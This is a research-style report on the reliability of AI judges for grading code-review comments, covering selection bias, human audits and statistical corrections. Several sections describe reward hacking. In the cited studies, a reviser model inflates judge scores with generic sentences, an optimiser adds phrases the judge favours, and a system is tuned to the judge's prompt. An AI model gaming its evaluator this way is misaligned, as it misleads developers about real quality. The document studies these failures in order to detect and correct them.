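Liao and colleagues did not test code review, but the same risk could arise there. A team might first ask its judge whether each review comment is technically correct, then add rules about relevance, tone, length and formatting. If the added rules make the judge more lenient about correctness, comparing version B's score under the new rules with version A's score under the old ones could show a false gain. Asking about correctness in a separate request avoids this interaction but requires more judge calls.

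Telling the judge to work through the rules one at a time takes less computation but is unreliable. Requiring a written verdict on every rule reduced conflicts for three of the six judges and increased them for two. Further training helped, as did an automatic procedure that repeatedly rewrote the rules without changing the judge. Both aim to make a judge's verdicts consistent with one another. If a judge accepts a false comment when it sees the correctness rule alone, training it to give the same verdict with the full list will preserve the mistake.

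## What happens when a system is tuned or selected by its judge

The judging errors described so far distort the score of a finished system. Many teams also use the judge during development, to decide which prompt to keep, which version to release or which outputs to train on. The judge's errors then change the system as well as its score.

### From grading to tuning

In a typical cycle, the reviewer model writes comments, the judge grades them, and the team keeps what scored well. The team might release the highest-scoring version, start the next rewrite from the best-scoring prompt, or train the model on the comments the judge accepted. The judge then grades the next version's comments.

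Suppose the team trains the model on comments the judge accepted. If half of 1,000 comments are valid, a judge with roughly GLM-5.3's error rates accepts 495 valid comments and 395 invalid ones. The score is then 89%, and about 56% of the training set is valid. If the trained model writes exactly the kinds of comments in that set, validity rises by 6 points. The score rises by 11 points, because the judge has already accepted comments of all these kinds and, if its verdicts are consistent, now accepts nearly everything.

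Real training would not copy the set so exactly. About half of the gain in this example is a real improvement, which comes from removing 105 invalid comments and only 5 valid ones. The rest is drift towards outputs that the judge consistently accepts more readily than others that are equally good. The invalid comments left in the training set are the ones this judge can't detect, so its false acceptance rate rises. When a team tries many versions, luck adds to the reported gain, because a version with a lucky score is more likely to be chosen.

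### The best of ten versions

Suppose the team writes ten equally good versions of a prompt. Their scores will still differ. If the scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest is on average 1.54 standard deviations, or 4.6 points, above the mean. The team can expect to report a gain of 4.6 points without having improved anything. The expected gain is 1.7 points with two versions and 7.5 points with a hundred.

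Sampling alone produces a standard deviation of 3 points when the judge accepts 80% of comments and grades about 180 per version. With 1,000 comments per version, the standard deviation falls to 1.3 points and the expected false gain falls to 1.9 points. Version B's 10-point lead in the running example is therefore too large to come from luck alone, even if version B was the best of ten.

Equally good versions can also get different scores because of the judge's biases. A version that phrases its comments in a way the judge favours will score higher on any set of pull requests. Suppose sampling contributes a standard deviation of 2.4 points and bias contributes 1.8, which combine to 3 because variances add. On average, about 3 of the winner's 4.6 points then come from sampling luck and about 1.7 from bias. Regrading the winner on fresh pull requests removes the points due to luck but not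 those due to bias, even though accurate human graders would find no gain.

In practice some versions are better than others, so choosing the highest score tends to pick a better one. The last two columns of the table add real differences in validity with a standard deviation of 4 points. The judge's scores reflect these differences in full in one column, while in the other a lenient judge shrinks them to a fifth of their size, as GLM-5.3's error rates would.

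| Average gain of the best of ten, in points | Equally good versions | Real differences, judge reflects them in full | Real differences, judge shrinks them to a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score on the items used to choose | 4.6 | 7.7 | 4.8 |
| Judge's score on fresh items | 1.7 | 5.9 | 1.9 |
| Actual validity | 0 | 4.9 | 1.6 |

Selection works well in the middle case, where perfect knowledge of validity would have raised the gain only slightly, to 6.2 points. With the lenient judge, the scores look almost the same as when all ten versions are equally good. The score gain on fresh items would be about 2 points either way, so the team would need evidence from outside the judge to tell whether validity had risen by 1.6 points or not at all.

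Tuning usually takes several rounds, each starting from the last winner. Gains from matching the judge's taste build up over these rounds, even if the team uses fresh items each time to keep lucky gains from doing so. Choosing among ten equally good versions in each of five rounds would raise the score by about 8 points without improving validity, assuming the same spread among versions in every round. Versions that share most of their text would probably differ less, so the effect would be smaller.

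Teams can overfit the judge's own prompt in the same way. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), one engineer's account of several months of automatic prompt tuning, describes a judge that rated code quality from 1 to 5. After tuning on 15 code directories, the judge matched the reference rating exactly on 80% of them, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If it still matched 80% of the 15, it matched about 41% of the other 39. Overfitting may not explain the whole drop, because the reference ratings for the 15 came from senior engineers, while those for the other 39 came from a model calibrated to the engineers' ratings.

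Wahi also reports a gain that held up on new tasks. In a set of 100 contract-editing tasks, tuning raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 used for tuning and by 10.5 points on the 19 held back. The similar gains make luck a less likely explanation, although 10.5 points is only 2 of the 19 tasks. An AI judge graded both groups, so the result doesn't rule out drift towards the judge's preferences.

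### Drift over rounds of tuning

Some of Wahi's other systems looked for violations in contracts and explained each finding, and an AI judge compared the explanations with those of human reviewers. An automatic optimiser rewrote one system's prompt so that every explanation opened with set phrases containing terms the judge favoured. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in finding violations did not change.

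Wahi concludes that the gain came entirely from wording. That is plausible, but precision doesn't measure how good an explanation is, so it can't settle the question. Each of these test sets also has fewer than 20 cases. No single number of cases below 20 can produce both percentages, so the two rates were probably calculated from different numbers of cases.

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, had one copy of a model grade a college application essay and suggest changes, and another copy revise it. They ran five rounds on each of 23 essays, under four settings that varied how much of the earlier exchange each copy saw. Three people with a background in the humanities graded each version using the same criteria as the model judge, and nobody graded two versions from the same sequence. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the results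 are now mainly of historical interest.

With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which levelled off and then fell in the last round. The judge's scores and the human scores both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller, and the human scores rose in the later rounds.

One published GPT-3.5 example shows how this can happen. After the first revision, the judge asked for more about how the experience had shaped the student's leadership style. The author model changed a few phrases in the opening paragraph and added two sentences at the end, saying in general terms that the experience had shaped the student's understanding of leadership and influenced their leadership style. The judge then raised its depth score from 7 to 9 out of 10.

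Stable preferences don't fully explain these results. A third copy of GPT-3.5 graded each version without seeing the earlier exchange, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. When the judge and the author saw different amounts of the exchange, the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was not statistically significant. Much of the inflation therefore seems to have come from grading within a shared conversation about improving the essay, which a team can avoid by starting a new session for each grade. Pan, He and colleagues always used the same model as author and judge, so we can't tell from their experiment how much of the effect depended on that.

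Later work on code has found similar problems using tests or other automatic measures instead of an AI judge. In *SpecBench* (2026), models repeatedly optimised code against a public evaluation, and the gap between their public and private evaluation scores widened as they took more steps. *COBALT* (2026) gave models faulty test results and found that even recent ones often followed the incorrect feedback instead of the intended behaviour.

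These results make it unlikely that the problem was confined to early models or to subjective tasks such as essay writing. They are weaker evidence about AI judges, whose errors may be easier or harder to exploit than those of a faulty test. Repeated revision can also help. In *CR-Bench-v2*, reviewer models found a larger share of known defects after rounds of self-criticism, according to all three judges.

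### Systems that know the evaluation

Developers who know how a judge grades can tune a system to it without running the judge repeatedly. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz and colleagues measured how such knowledge affected Crucible, the report generator that writes its own list of likely facts. The test covered 19 report requests, for which human assessors had listed the required facts without help from a model. Crucible and the judge both used Llama 3.3 70B.

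When Crucible used the judge's prompt to discard sentences whose citations did not support them, its score for citation support rose by 18% to 20%. When it received the list of required facts, the share of those facts in its reports rose by 44% to 59%. With both the prompt and the list, it scored between 0.97 and 0.99 out of 1 on all four measures.

Dietz and colleagues do not consider these scores real achievements, but the two kinds of knowledge have different effects. A report that covers the facts experts listed may well be better, but Crucible wouldn't have that list for the next request, so the gain is like one from leaked test questions. Discarding sentences that their citations don't support works on any request, and it improves the reports to the extent that the judge's citation check is accurate.

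Early results from 2025 suggest that the check misses a good deal. In one shared task, filtering raised the judge's citation support score from 0.83 to 0.99, and the judge found no real difference between the team's approaches, which all scored from 0.97 to 0.99. In another 2025 task, human assessors graded the citations, and the team's methods scored from 0.59 to 0.80. The tasks differed, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a judge that gives everything 0.97 or more would miss differences as large as the ones the assessors found.

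The researchers also read two reports on one topic, one from the basic system and one from the version with both kinds of knowledge. The researchers disagreed about which report contained more relevant facts, but one of them found the second report's citations more faithful. They recommend that future systems adopt the citation filter, even though it makes this judge's citation score unreliable.

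### Search systems that use the judge's grades

Research on search has better evidence of real improvement, because human assessors graded results from many systems. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) reported the test in which UMBRELA's grades were used both to sort the results and to score them. Re-sorting the results also improved their scores when human grades were used.

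Clarke's team at the University of Waterloo had also entered two systems in the shared task, and both used a model's judgments to rank the results.

| System | Place by UMBRELA's grades | Place by human grades |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline | 7th | 9th |
| Baseline re-sorted by an AI judge | 3rd | 4th |
| System built to score well with an AI judge | 5th | 28th |

The re-sorted baseline was a real improvement, and UMBRELA measured it about right. The other system relied on grades from GPT-4o, which UMBRELA also uses, and most of that system's apparent success was false. UMBRELA's grades put both systems in the top five, so the grades could not show which one had really improved.

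Re-sorting also reduced agreement about which systems were best. For the top 60 systems, Kendall's tau between the human and UMBRELA rankings fell from 0.84 to 0.63. For the top 20, it fell only from 0.51 to 0.44, so most of the disagreement about the leading systems existed before the evaluation became circular. Some of the drop may have come from sorting every system's results by the same grades, which made the systems more alike, and systems with close scores easily swap ranks.

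Among the top five systems, tau was −0.40, so the two rankings disagreed on 7 of the 10 pairs. This is the paper's most striking figure but also one of its weakest, because two unrelated rankings of five systems would agree that poorly about a quarter of the time, and human assessors had graded only 27 queries.

### Whether UMBRELA can replace human assessors

Clarke and Dietz were responding to *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024), which argued that UMBRELA's grades can replace fully human ones for measuring a system's overall performance. Upadhyay and colleagues compared the two kinds of grading on 77 entries from 19 teams in the same shared task and found a tau of 0.89 between the rankings. They also tried two ways of combining UMBRELA with human assessors, and neither brought the rankings closer to those from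 fully human grading. If adding human assessors doesn't measurably improve the rankings, the cost is hard to justify.

The case has other strengths. Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that the queries were new, so GPT-4o could not have learned the answers in training. *UMBRELA* (2024), the paper that introduced the tool, had found significant correlations with human assessments on shared tasks from 2019 to 2023. The result also doesn't depend entirely on one company's model. In *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?*, Farzi and Dietz (2025) got comparable results with DeepSeek V3, though smaller models did worse.

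However, Upadhyay and colleagues also found that UMBRELA was more lenient than human assessors and that tau was only 0.55 for individual topics. Clarke and Dietz add that a high overall tau is partly due to very weak systems, which any method can rank at the bottom. Among the top 20 systems, before any re-sorting, UMBRELA and the human assessors disagreed on 24% of pairs. These pairs matter most to researchers who reuse a test set, because they are often trying to show that a new system beats the best existing ones.

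A second group of human assessors would probably also reorder some of the top 20, so UMBRELA doesn't account for all of that 24%. The study is good evidence that UMBRELA could separate strong from weak systems among the 2024 entries. It is much weaker evidence that UMBRELA could detect small differences between the best systems, and it can't show how well UMBRELA would grade systems that later use its judgments.

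### Why a judge's validation can expire

Dietz argues in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* (2026) that a judge's success can make it unreliable. Researchers validate a judge by comparing its grades with human ones on existing systems. Good agreement encourages developers to put similar judges inside their systems to sort results, filter training data or supply training labels. Human graders confirm that this often makes the systems better, so more developers do it. The judge then grades systems that use the same signal it does. Few of the systems in the validation did, so the old agreement figure no longer describes the judge's accuracy. Dietz calls this the co-adaptation spiral.

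She lists four conditions for trustworthy AI grading. The judge must be independent of the systems it grades and should answer narrow questions instead of giving one overall grade. The answer key should contain human material that a model couldn't guess, and people must keep auditing the results. The organisers of an evaluation can arrange the last three, but independence depends on what developers choose to build.

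Dietz also expects judges to reach a ceiling, even when they have no connection to the systems they grade. Once the best systems satisfy everything a judge can check, the judge can't tell them apart, although people still might. The citation scores of 0.97 to 0.99 are consistent with this, but those systems had also used the judge's prompt.

*Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tests the argument on a small scale. A re-ranker is a model that re-sorts search results by how relevant they seem. The researchers had eight re-rankers from three families grade nine search systems, eight of which used those same re-rankers. As a judge, the largest monoT5 model ranked the systems in a 2019 shared task much as human assessors had, with a tau of about 0.90, which is high enough to pass validation by the usual standard.

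When the monoT5 judges graded the nine systems, they tended to place their own family first and the RankLLaMA family second. In human grades from 2019, both RankLLaMA systems scored slightly ahead of all three monoT5 systems. The RankLLaMA judges also favoured their own family, but the human grades largely agreed with them. Each of the two RankLLaMA judges put its own re-ranker first and the other's second, which is a better sign of bias. The third family, Rank1, is harder to assess because human assessors had never graded many of the documents it placed near the top.

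These results support the central claim that a judge's agreement with people on one set of systems doesn't guarantee agreement on systems built from that judge. Dietz also warns that worse systems may win and that companies may adopt them, which is plausible, but she documents no case of it. Clarke and Dietz's simulation shows how much damage could result when systems fully adopt the judge, since every system in it used exactly the grades later used to score it. Systems that use a similar judge, or use one only to filter training data, may be affected less.

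*When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, a plain-language version of Dietz's paper, claims that developers can build any judge-side safeguard into their systems, for example by training against a panel of judges or varied prompts. The warning is fair for procedures that stay the same for years, but it understates what safeguards can do in the meantime. In *DoGMaTiQ*, Llama's lists of facts inflated Crucible's scores but Claude's did not. Developers also can't train directly on answers that the organisers have kept secret.

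The paper argues that human judgment cannot become a reusable part of a system in the same way. Developers can train on past human grades too, but they can't build in a person's assessment of an output that doesn't exist yet. Dietz therefore recommends comparing the judge with fresh human grades of current systems in every evaluation cycle. A team that tunes version B with its judge would likewise need to remeasure the judge's error rates.

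## Checking and correcting AI grades with a human sample

The team can find out whether version B is better by having people label a random sample of comments from both versions. It can estimate validity from those labels alone, without using the judge's scores. It can also use the labels to measure the judge's error rates on each version, and then use those rates to correct the judge's scores on the many comments nobody read.

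### Choosing the comments

Both versions should review the same recent pull requests, and the team should then randomly sample comments from each version. Comments that users complained about are useful for finding faults, but not for estimating how common those faults are.

The team can randomly sample a larger share of the kinds of comments on which the judge probably errs, such as claims that depend on files outside the change, as long as it weights the results afterwards. Suppose 300 of version B's 1,000 comments depend on other files. Reviewers label 100 of these and find 30 valid, then label 100 of the remaining 700 and find 60 valid. Pooling the labels gives 45%, but weighting each group by its share of all comments gives the correct estimate, 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 60%, or 51%.

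Every kind of comment needs some human labels, including those that look safe. If half of version B's 1,000 comments are valid and the judge has *s* = 0.99 and *f* = 0.81, it makes 410 errors, 405 of them among the comments it accepted. A team that rechecked only the rejected comments would find only the other five. Rechecking only the comments on which two judges disagree also misses every error the judges share.

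### How many labels the audit needs

The number of labels depends mostly on the size of the difference the team wants to detect. For each version, it is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true shares of valid comments in versions A and B. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when the versions are equally good. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference of this size, to 80%.

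| True validity, A → B | Labels per version |
|---|---|
| 80% → 90% | about 200 |
| 50% → 60% | about 385 |
| 50% → 55% | about 1,560 |
| 50% → 52% | about 9,800 |

If both versions have a true score of 50%, an audit with 385 human labels for each will show a difference near zero, with a 95% margin of error of about 7 points. That many labels is usually enough to expose a false 10-point gain, but far too few to check the 1- or 2-point gains that many teams report.

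The formula assumes the comments are independent. Comments on the same pull request often aren't, because one error about what a change does can lead a reviewer model to write several false comments. If the sample has five comments per pull request and labels on the same pull request have a correlation of 0.1, the team needs about 40% more labels, or 540 per version.

### What reviewers should see

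Reviewers need to know the programming language well and have access to the whole project, so they can look up definitions and run tests. They should not see which version produced a comment or the judge's verdict. It also helps if none of them worked on version B.

The judge's verdict should be hidden from human graders because people drift towards suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this with 410 online workers, who labelled quotes from community conversations by theme, such as vaccine hesitancy. Five people labelled each quote. Some worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B. The suggestions appeared as plain text, text marked as coming from AI, or answers already highlighted on the form.

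The workers accepted so many suggestions that the overall distribution of labels changed significantly. When Schroeder and colleagues used the assisted labels to evaluate the models, the models' measured performance rose. The suggestions did not save time. On the New York quotes, workers took 54 seconds on average without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them, although the assisted groups also answered an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Most assisted groups felt more confident in their answers. Marking the suggestions as AI-written made no notable difference to how helpful workers found them.

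These were subjective tasks, and a reviewer who can run the code may be harder to sway. But agreeing with a verdict on the screen takes less effort than checking a claim about code. Even moderate drift toward the judge's verdicts would damage the audit. Suppose validity is 50% in both versions, and reviewers adopt the judge's verdict on 30% of comments and label the rest correctly. The audit would then report 59% for version A and 62% for version B, a false gain of 3 points. The judge's agreement with reviewers on version B would rise from 59% to 71%, making the judge look better too.

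### Settling disagreements

At least two reviewers should label each comment independently, and a third should decide when they disagree. Before labelling starts, the team should write the rule and decide what to do with comments nobody can resolve. Dropping those comments could favour one version, and 20 unresolved comments out of 385 leave validity uncertain by about 5 percentage points. The team should also keep the original labels, since the rate of disagreement shows how hard the question was.

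A majority vote can hide the reason for a disagreement. In an opinion piece for the Hindustan Times, the software engineer Spurthi Tallam recommends finding the cause first. If a reviewer missed a fact, the team corrects the label, but if the instructions didn't cover the case, the team changes them and rechecks earlier labels. In code review, for instance, reviewers might disagree about whether a true comment attached to the wrong line is valid. Because they disagree about the definition of "valid", a third reviewer's vote on one comment doesn't settle how to label similar ones.

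Tallam also cites an analysis of 284 papers that evaluated long AI-written texts. Over half did not report how well their reviewers agreed, and fewer than one in three described how they settled disagreements. Without this information, readers can't tell how reliable a "human-verified" score is.

### Correcting a score with the judge's error rates

The score formula given earlier, *R* = *p*·*s* + (1 − *p*)·*f*, can be solved for *p*:

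*p* = (*R* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Here *p* is the share of valid comments to be estimated, *R* is the judge's reported score, and *s* and *f* are the judge's true and false acceptance rates. Lee and colleagues recommend this correction and estimate *s* and *f* from a human-labelled sample.

Suppose the judge grades 2,000 of version B's comments and accepts 90%. People and the judge both grade another 200, drawn at random. People find 100 of them valid and 100 invalid. The judge accepts 99 of the valid comments and 81 of the invalid ones. The correction gives (0.90 − 0.81) / (0.99 − 0.81), or 50%, which is the true validity.

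The estimate depends heavily on a few labels. It would be 59% if the judge had accepted 77 of the 100 invalid comments in the audit, and 36% if it had accepted 85. Differences of this size can easily arise by chance in a sample of 100.

The formula for the variance, the square of the standard error, shows why:

Var(*p*) = [*R*(1 − *R*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)²·*f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *p*²·*s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / (*s* − *f*)²

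The judge grades *n* comments, and the audit contains *m*₀ invalid and *m*₁ valid ones. The three terms in the brackets are the variances from the judge's score, *f* and *s*. The formula divides them by (*s* − *f*)², which is 0.032 for this judge, and so multiplies the variance by about 31. The resulting standard error is 11.8 points, while the 200 human labels alone would give an estimate of 50% with a standard error of 3.5 points.

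Lee and colleagues suggest using a small pilot to decide how to divide the audit between valid and invalid comments. For this judge, 160 invalid and 40 valid comments would be close to ideal, but the standard error would still be 10.4 points.

### The prediction-powered estimate

Another correction starts from the judge's average score and adds the average amount by which people disagreed with it:

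*p* = *R* + average of (human label − judge's verdict)

*R* comes from the 2,000 judged comments, and the second term comes from the 200 audited ones. Each human label or judge verdict counts as 1 for valid and 0 for invalid. In the example, the judge rejected one comment that people called valid, a difference of +1, and accepted 81 that they called invalid, a difference of −1 each. The differences add up to −80, an average of −0.40 over the 200 audited comments. The estimate is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50, or 50%.

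Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed the general method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). Its confidence intervals are valid without any assumption about how the predictions were made, so they hold even if the judge is biased, error-prone or related to the reviewer model. More accurate predictions make the intervals narrower. The human labels have to come from a random sample of the outputs in question, or from a correctly weighted sample.

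The standard error here is 3.6 points, slightly worse than the 3.5 from the human labels alone. The judge removes no uncertainty, and the sampling error in its own score adds a little. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by choosing how much weight to give the judge:

*p* = *H* + *λ*(*R* − *R*ₐ)

*H* is the share of audited comments that people called valid, and *R*ₐ is the share of the same comments that the judge accepted. Setting *λ* = 1 gives the estimate above, and setting *λ* = 0 uses only the human labels. The value that gives the smallest error lies in between and can be calculated from the data. For the lenient judge, it is about 0.45.

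The table compares standard errors, in percentage points, when true validity is 50%, the judge grades 2,000 comments, and people label another 200.

| Method | *s* = 0.99, *f* = 0.81 | *s* = 0.95, *f* = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Correction with error rates | 11.8 | 2.5 |
| Prediction-powered estimate | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Prediction-powered estimate with the best *λ* | 3.4 | 2.1 |

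The correction with error rates does worse in both columns because it doesn't use the share of audited comments that were valid. This is also its main advantage, because the labelled set can then have a different share of valid comments from the new set. If the team reuses an old labelled set in which only 25% of comments were valid, the unweighted prediction-powered estimate for version B would be about 30%, while the correction with error rates would still average about 50%. Lee and colleagues prefer the correction for this reason, but it works only if the judge's error rates are the same on the old and new comments.

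### How many labels a judge can save

With *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.10, the prediction-powered estimate from 200 human labels is about as precise as an estimate from 500 human labels alone. With the lenient judge, the plain method saves no labels, and using the best *λ* saves about 18.

Collecting more verdicts from the same judge soon stops reducing the number of human labels needed. Even with unlimited verdicts and the best *λ*, the team still needs a fraction 1 − *r*² of the labels it would need without the judge, where *r* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% takes 385 labels per version without a judge. The lenient judge, with a correlation of 0.30, would reduce that to about 350, and the accurate judge, with a correlation of 0.85, would reduce it to about 105. Halving the number of labels requires a correlation of about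 0.71.

Lee and colleagues similarly asked when the correction with error rates beats using the same number of human labels directly. If half of the outputs are valid and the judge has equal error rates on valid and invalid outputs, their formula implies that the judge must be right more than about 85% of the time. They tested seven judges on contests from Chatbot Arena, treating users' votes as correct. None met the formula's condition, though stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, another chatbot benchmark, so whether the correction beats human labels alone depends on the task as well as the judge.

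In code review, the judges tested on CRJudgeBench are far from that level. Even Sentinel, the best of them, caught only 38% of the invalid comments. Unless the team's own audit shows that its judge is much better, the team should expect to label nearly as many comments as it would without a judge. The judge can still help find weak comments during development.

### Why each version needs its own audit

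Reusing version A's error rates to correct version B's score halves the labelling, but it can make the comparison between the two versions much worse. In the running example, *f* is 0.61 on version A, and the correction gives (0.80 − 0.61) / (0.99 − 0.61), or 50%, which is right. Applying the same rates to version B's score of 90% gives 0.29 / 0.38, or 76%. This increases the false gain from 10 points in the raw scores to 26 points in the "corrected" scores.

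*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same failure in real data. It compared two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro questions, which have known answers. The table gives Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Biology (true lead +4.8) | Mathematics (true lead +0.3) |
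|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Error rates shared by both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Error rates measured for each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| Prediction-powered with the best *λ*, for each model | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, the judge separated right answers from wrong ones much better for Qwen (*s* − *f* = 0.38) than for Gemma (0.09). The raw scores put the wrong model ahead, and using the same error rates for both models put it much further ahead. Measuring the rates separately for each model removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to use. The prediction-powered estimate put the right model ahead but overstated its lead about threefold. This method should be right on average, so the labelled questions may have differed from the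 rest by chance.

A small audit may find no significant difference in the judge's error rates between two models only because the sample is too small. In the mathematics results, *s* − *f* was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the 95% interval for the difference included zero. A team could have concluded that the judge's error rates were the same for both models and used one set of rates for both. It would then have reported a clear lead for Qwen when the models were practically equal.

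Fiedler recommends publishing *s*, *f* and *s* − *f* with their uncertainty, along with the change in *s* − *f* between the models. If these look bad, he advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing whichever estimate looks best. With 100 invalid comments from each version, the margin on the difference in *f* is about 12 points, so the sample would detect the running example's rise from 0.61 to 0.81 but would probably miss a rise of 5 points.

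The team could also use a range for each error rate instead of a single value. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses such ranges and, in an extended version, lets the judge's error rates vary between types of output. A range better reflects what the team knows, but if the judge is weak, the resulting estimate will still be imprecise. If *f* is between 0.77 and 0.85, version B's validity could be anywhere from 36% to 59%.

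### Testing whether a judge can replace a person

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, by Nitay Calderon, Roi Reichart and Rotem Dror (2025), describes a way to test whether a judge is good enough to take one reviewer's place. The test leaves out one human annotator at a time and compares how well that person and the judge each agree with the remaining annotators. The judge wins the comparison if it agrees with them about as well as the person does. Its winning rate is the share of comparisons it wins, and a rate of at least 50% counts as grounds for using the judge.

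"About as well" depends on a tolerance, *ε*, which represents the time and money saved by not using a person. Suppose the judge matches the other experts at least as well as the left-out expert does on 65% of comments, and the left-out expert matches them at least as well as the judge does on 85%. (The shares add up to more than 100% because both include ties.) The judge's share is 0.20 lower, so with enough comments, the judge would win at a tolerance of 0.3 but lose at 0.1.

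*CR-Bench-v2* applied the test to Claude Sonnet 4.5, using the 60 comments that three experts had labelled. The judge's winning rate was 0% at every tolerance up to 0.2, 67% (two of the three experts) at 0.3, and 100% at 0.5. The researchers conclude that the judge is a justified substitute for an individual expert, given the cost of expert labour.

That conclusion depends on the tolerance. The researchers argue that work this slow and difficult justifies a tolerance of 0.2 or more, but at 0.2 the judge beat none of the experts. A team that considers 0.3 too generous can read the same result as a failure. The failure at 0.2 doesn't prove that the judge is that much worse than the experts, because a test on 60 comments can fail a judge that deserves to pass. The researchers found that the winning rate levelled off after about 50 comments, but they checked this by resampling the same 60.

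The original test requires all annotators to label the same items, which is awkward when each reviewer knows a different part of a project. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a few human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label, and checks whether agreement in the mixed group is nearly as high as in the all-human group. About 100 items are often enough. In the paper's experiments on real data, AI judges passed in about half of the set-ups, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

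A team cannot tell from either test whether a 10-point gain is real. A judge can match the experts by making the same mistakes they do, and it can pass the test on one version's comments while grading another version's much more leniently. The tests help a team decide whom to put on a labelling panel, but to compare two versions, the team still needs the judge's error rates on each.

### The objection that calibration cannot remove circularity

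Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, argue that grading by AI is circular by construction, and that neither a better model nor calibration can fix it. They use "semantic laundering" to mean treating a poorly supported claim as an observation because it came through a trusted channel, such as a software tool. For example, many systems record the output of a language model wrapped in a tool called "risk expert" the same way they record the result of a database query, even though the query returns information about the world and the model produces another claim.

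Romanchuk and Bondar's proof assumes that the system treats model claims and tool results as interchangeable, accepts every tool result as an observation, and lets model-written claims affect how much it trusts other claims. A model's output can then help certify a claim of the same kind. Using a stronger model as the judge doesn't prevent this, because its verdict is still a claim. They say the result doesn't hold for systems that keep model claims and tool results separate.

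The argument fits the team's original evaluation well, because the only evidence that version B's comments were valid was a model's claim that they were. It fits a corrected estimate much less well, because the human audit adds outside observations and the correction keeps them separate from the judge's verdicts. The correction uses the verdicts only as numbers, and the audit has measured how those numbers relate to the truth.

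The human labels make the plain prediction-powered estimate right on average, and a good judge can only make it more precise. If the judge flipped a coin for each comment, the estimate for version B would still average 50%, with a standard error of 5.1 points.

The objection does hold for some common practices. If a team calibrates its judge against a stronger model, it adds no outside evidence, and errors that both models share remain. If it assumes that the judge's error rates on version A also apply to version B, the audit supports only the result for version A. A corrected average also applies only to the whole set of comments, so an estimate that half of them are valid gives no reason to believe the judge about any particular comment.

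### The objection that human labels are unreliable

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) doubt the human labels themselves in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* They point out that human annotators agreed on only 66% of items in one well-known dataset and 63% in another, and that people overlook errors in long answers and favour answers that match their own false beliefs. They propose testing judges by their consistency, which requires no human labels.

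The test has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares every pair of answers in both orders. One measure counts how often its preference changes when the answers swap places. The other counts how many preferences would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. For example, a judge that prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X has no consistent ranking. In the harder half of the test, one model wrote all six answers, so they were similar in quality. Even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases.

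Human evaluators did worse, with inconsistent preferences in about 33% of pairs on complex tasks when the order changed. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats one person's preference as the truth. But two answers of nearly equal quality may have no correct ranking, whereas most technical claims about code are either true or false. The experts in *CR-Bench-v2* also disagreed often, although they had to judge whether a comment was useful as well as correct.

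Consistency is a reasonable minimum requirement for a judge and is easy to test, but it can't replace labels, because a judge can be consistently wrong. A judge that always prefers the longer answer would get a perfect score on both measures. A judge of review comments that accepted every comment would also get a perfect score if the test were whether it repeats its verdicts.

Feng and colleagues support their measures by showing that they correlate with accuracy on two existing benchmarks, at about 0.8 and 0.9 across the judges tested. One of those benchmarks, LLMBar, uses human-annotated answers, so the case for doing without human labels depends partly on them. The judges also differ widely in ability, and weak models tend to be both inconsistent and inaccurate. That is enough to produce a high correlation, even if consistency is a poor guide to which of two strong judges is more accurate.

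Checks that don't use labels can expose problems in an AI judge. *When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?* (Aly, Assaf and Kobti, 2026) tested a system in which several AI agents try to pick the correct code solution from a pair by breaking each solution into small claims and checking them. The system called the two solutions equally good in 78% to 95% of comparisons, probably because it often asked the same questions about both and so had no way to tell them apart. The logs showed that this happened in 77% of comparisons.

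Withholding a verdict in those cases raised the system's accuracy from 20.7% to 36.9% on the remaining half of the comparisons. The same model was right 73.4% of the time when asked directly which solution was correct. The check was therefore good at identifying verdicts with no basis, but most verdicts that passed it were still wrong, and Aly and colleagues needed correct answers to discover that.

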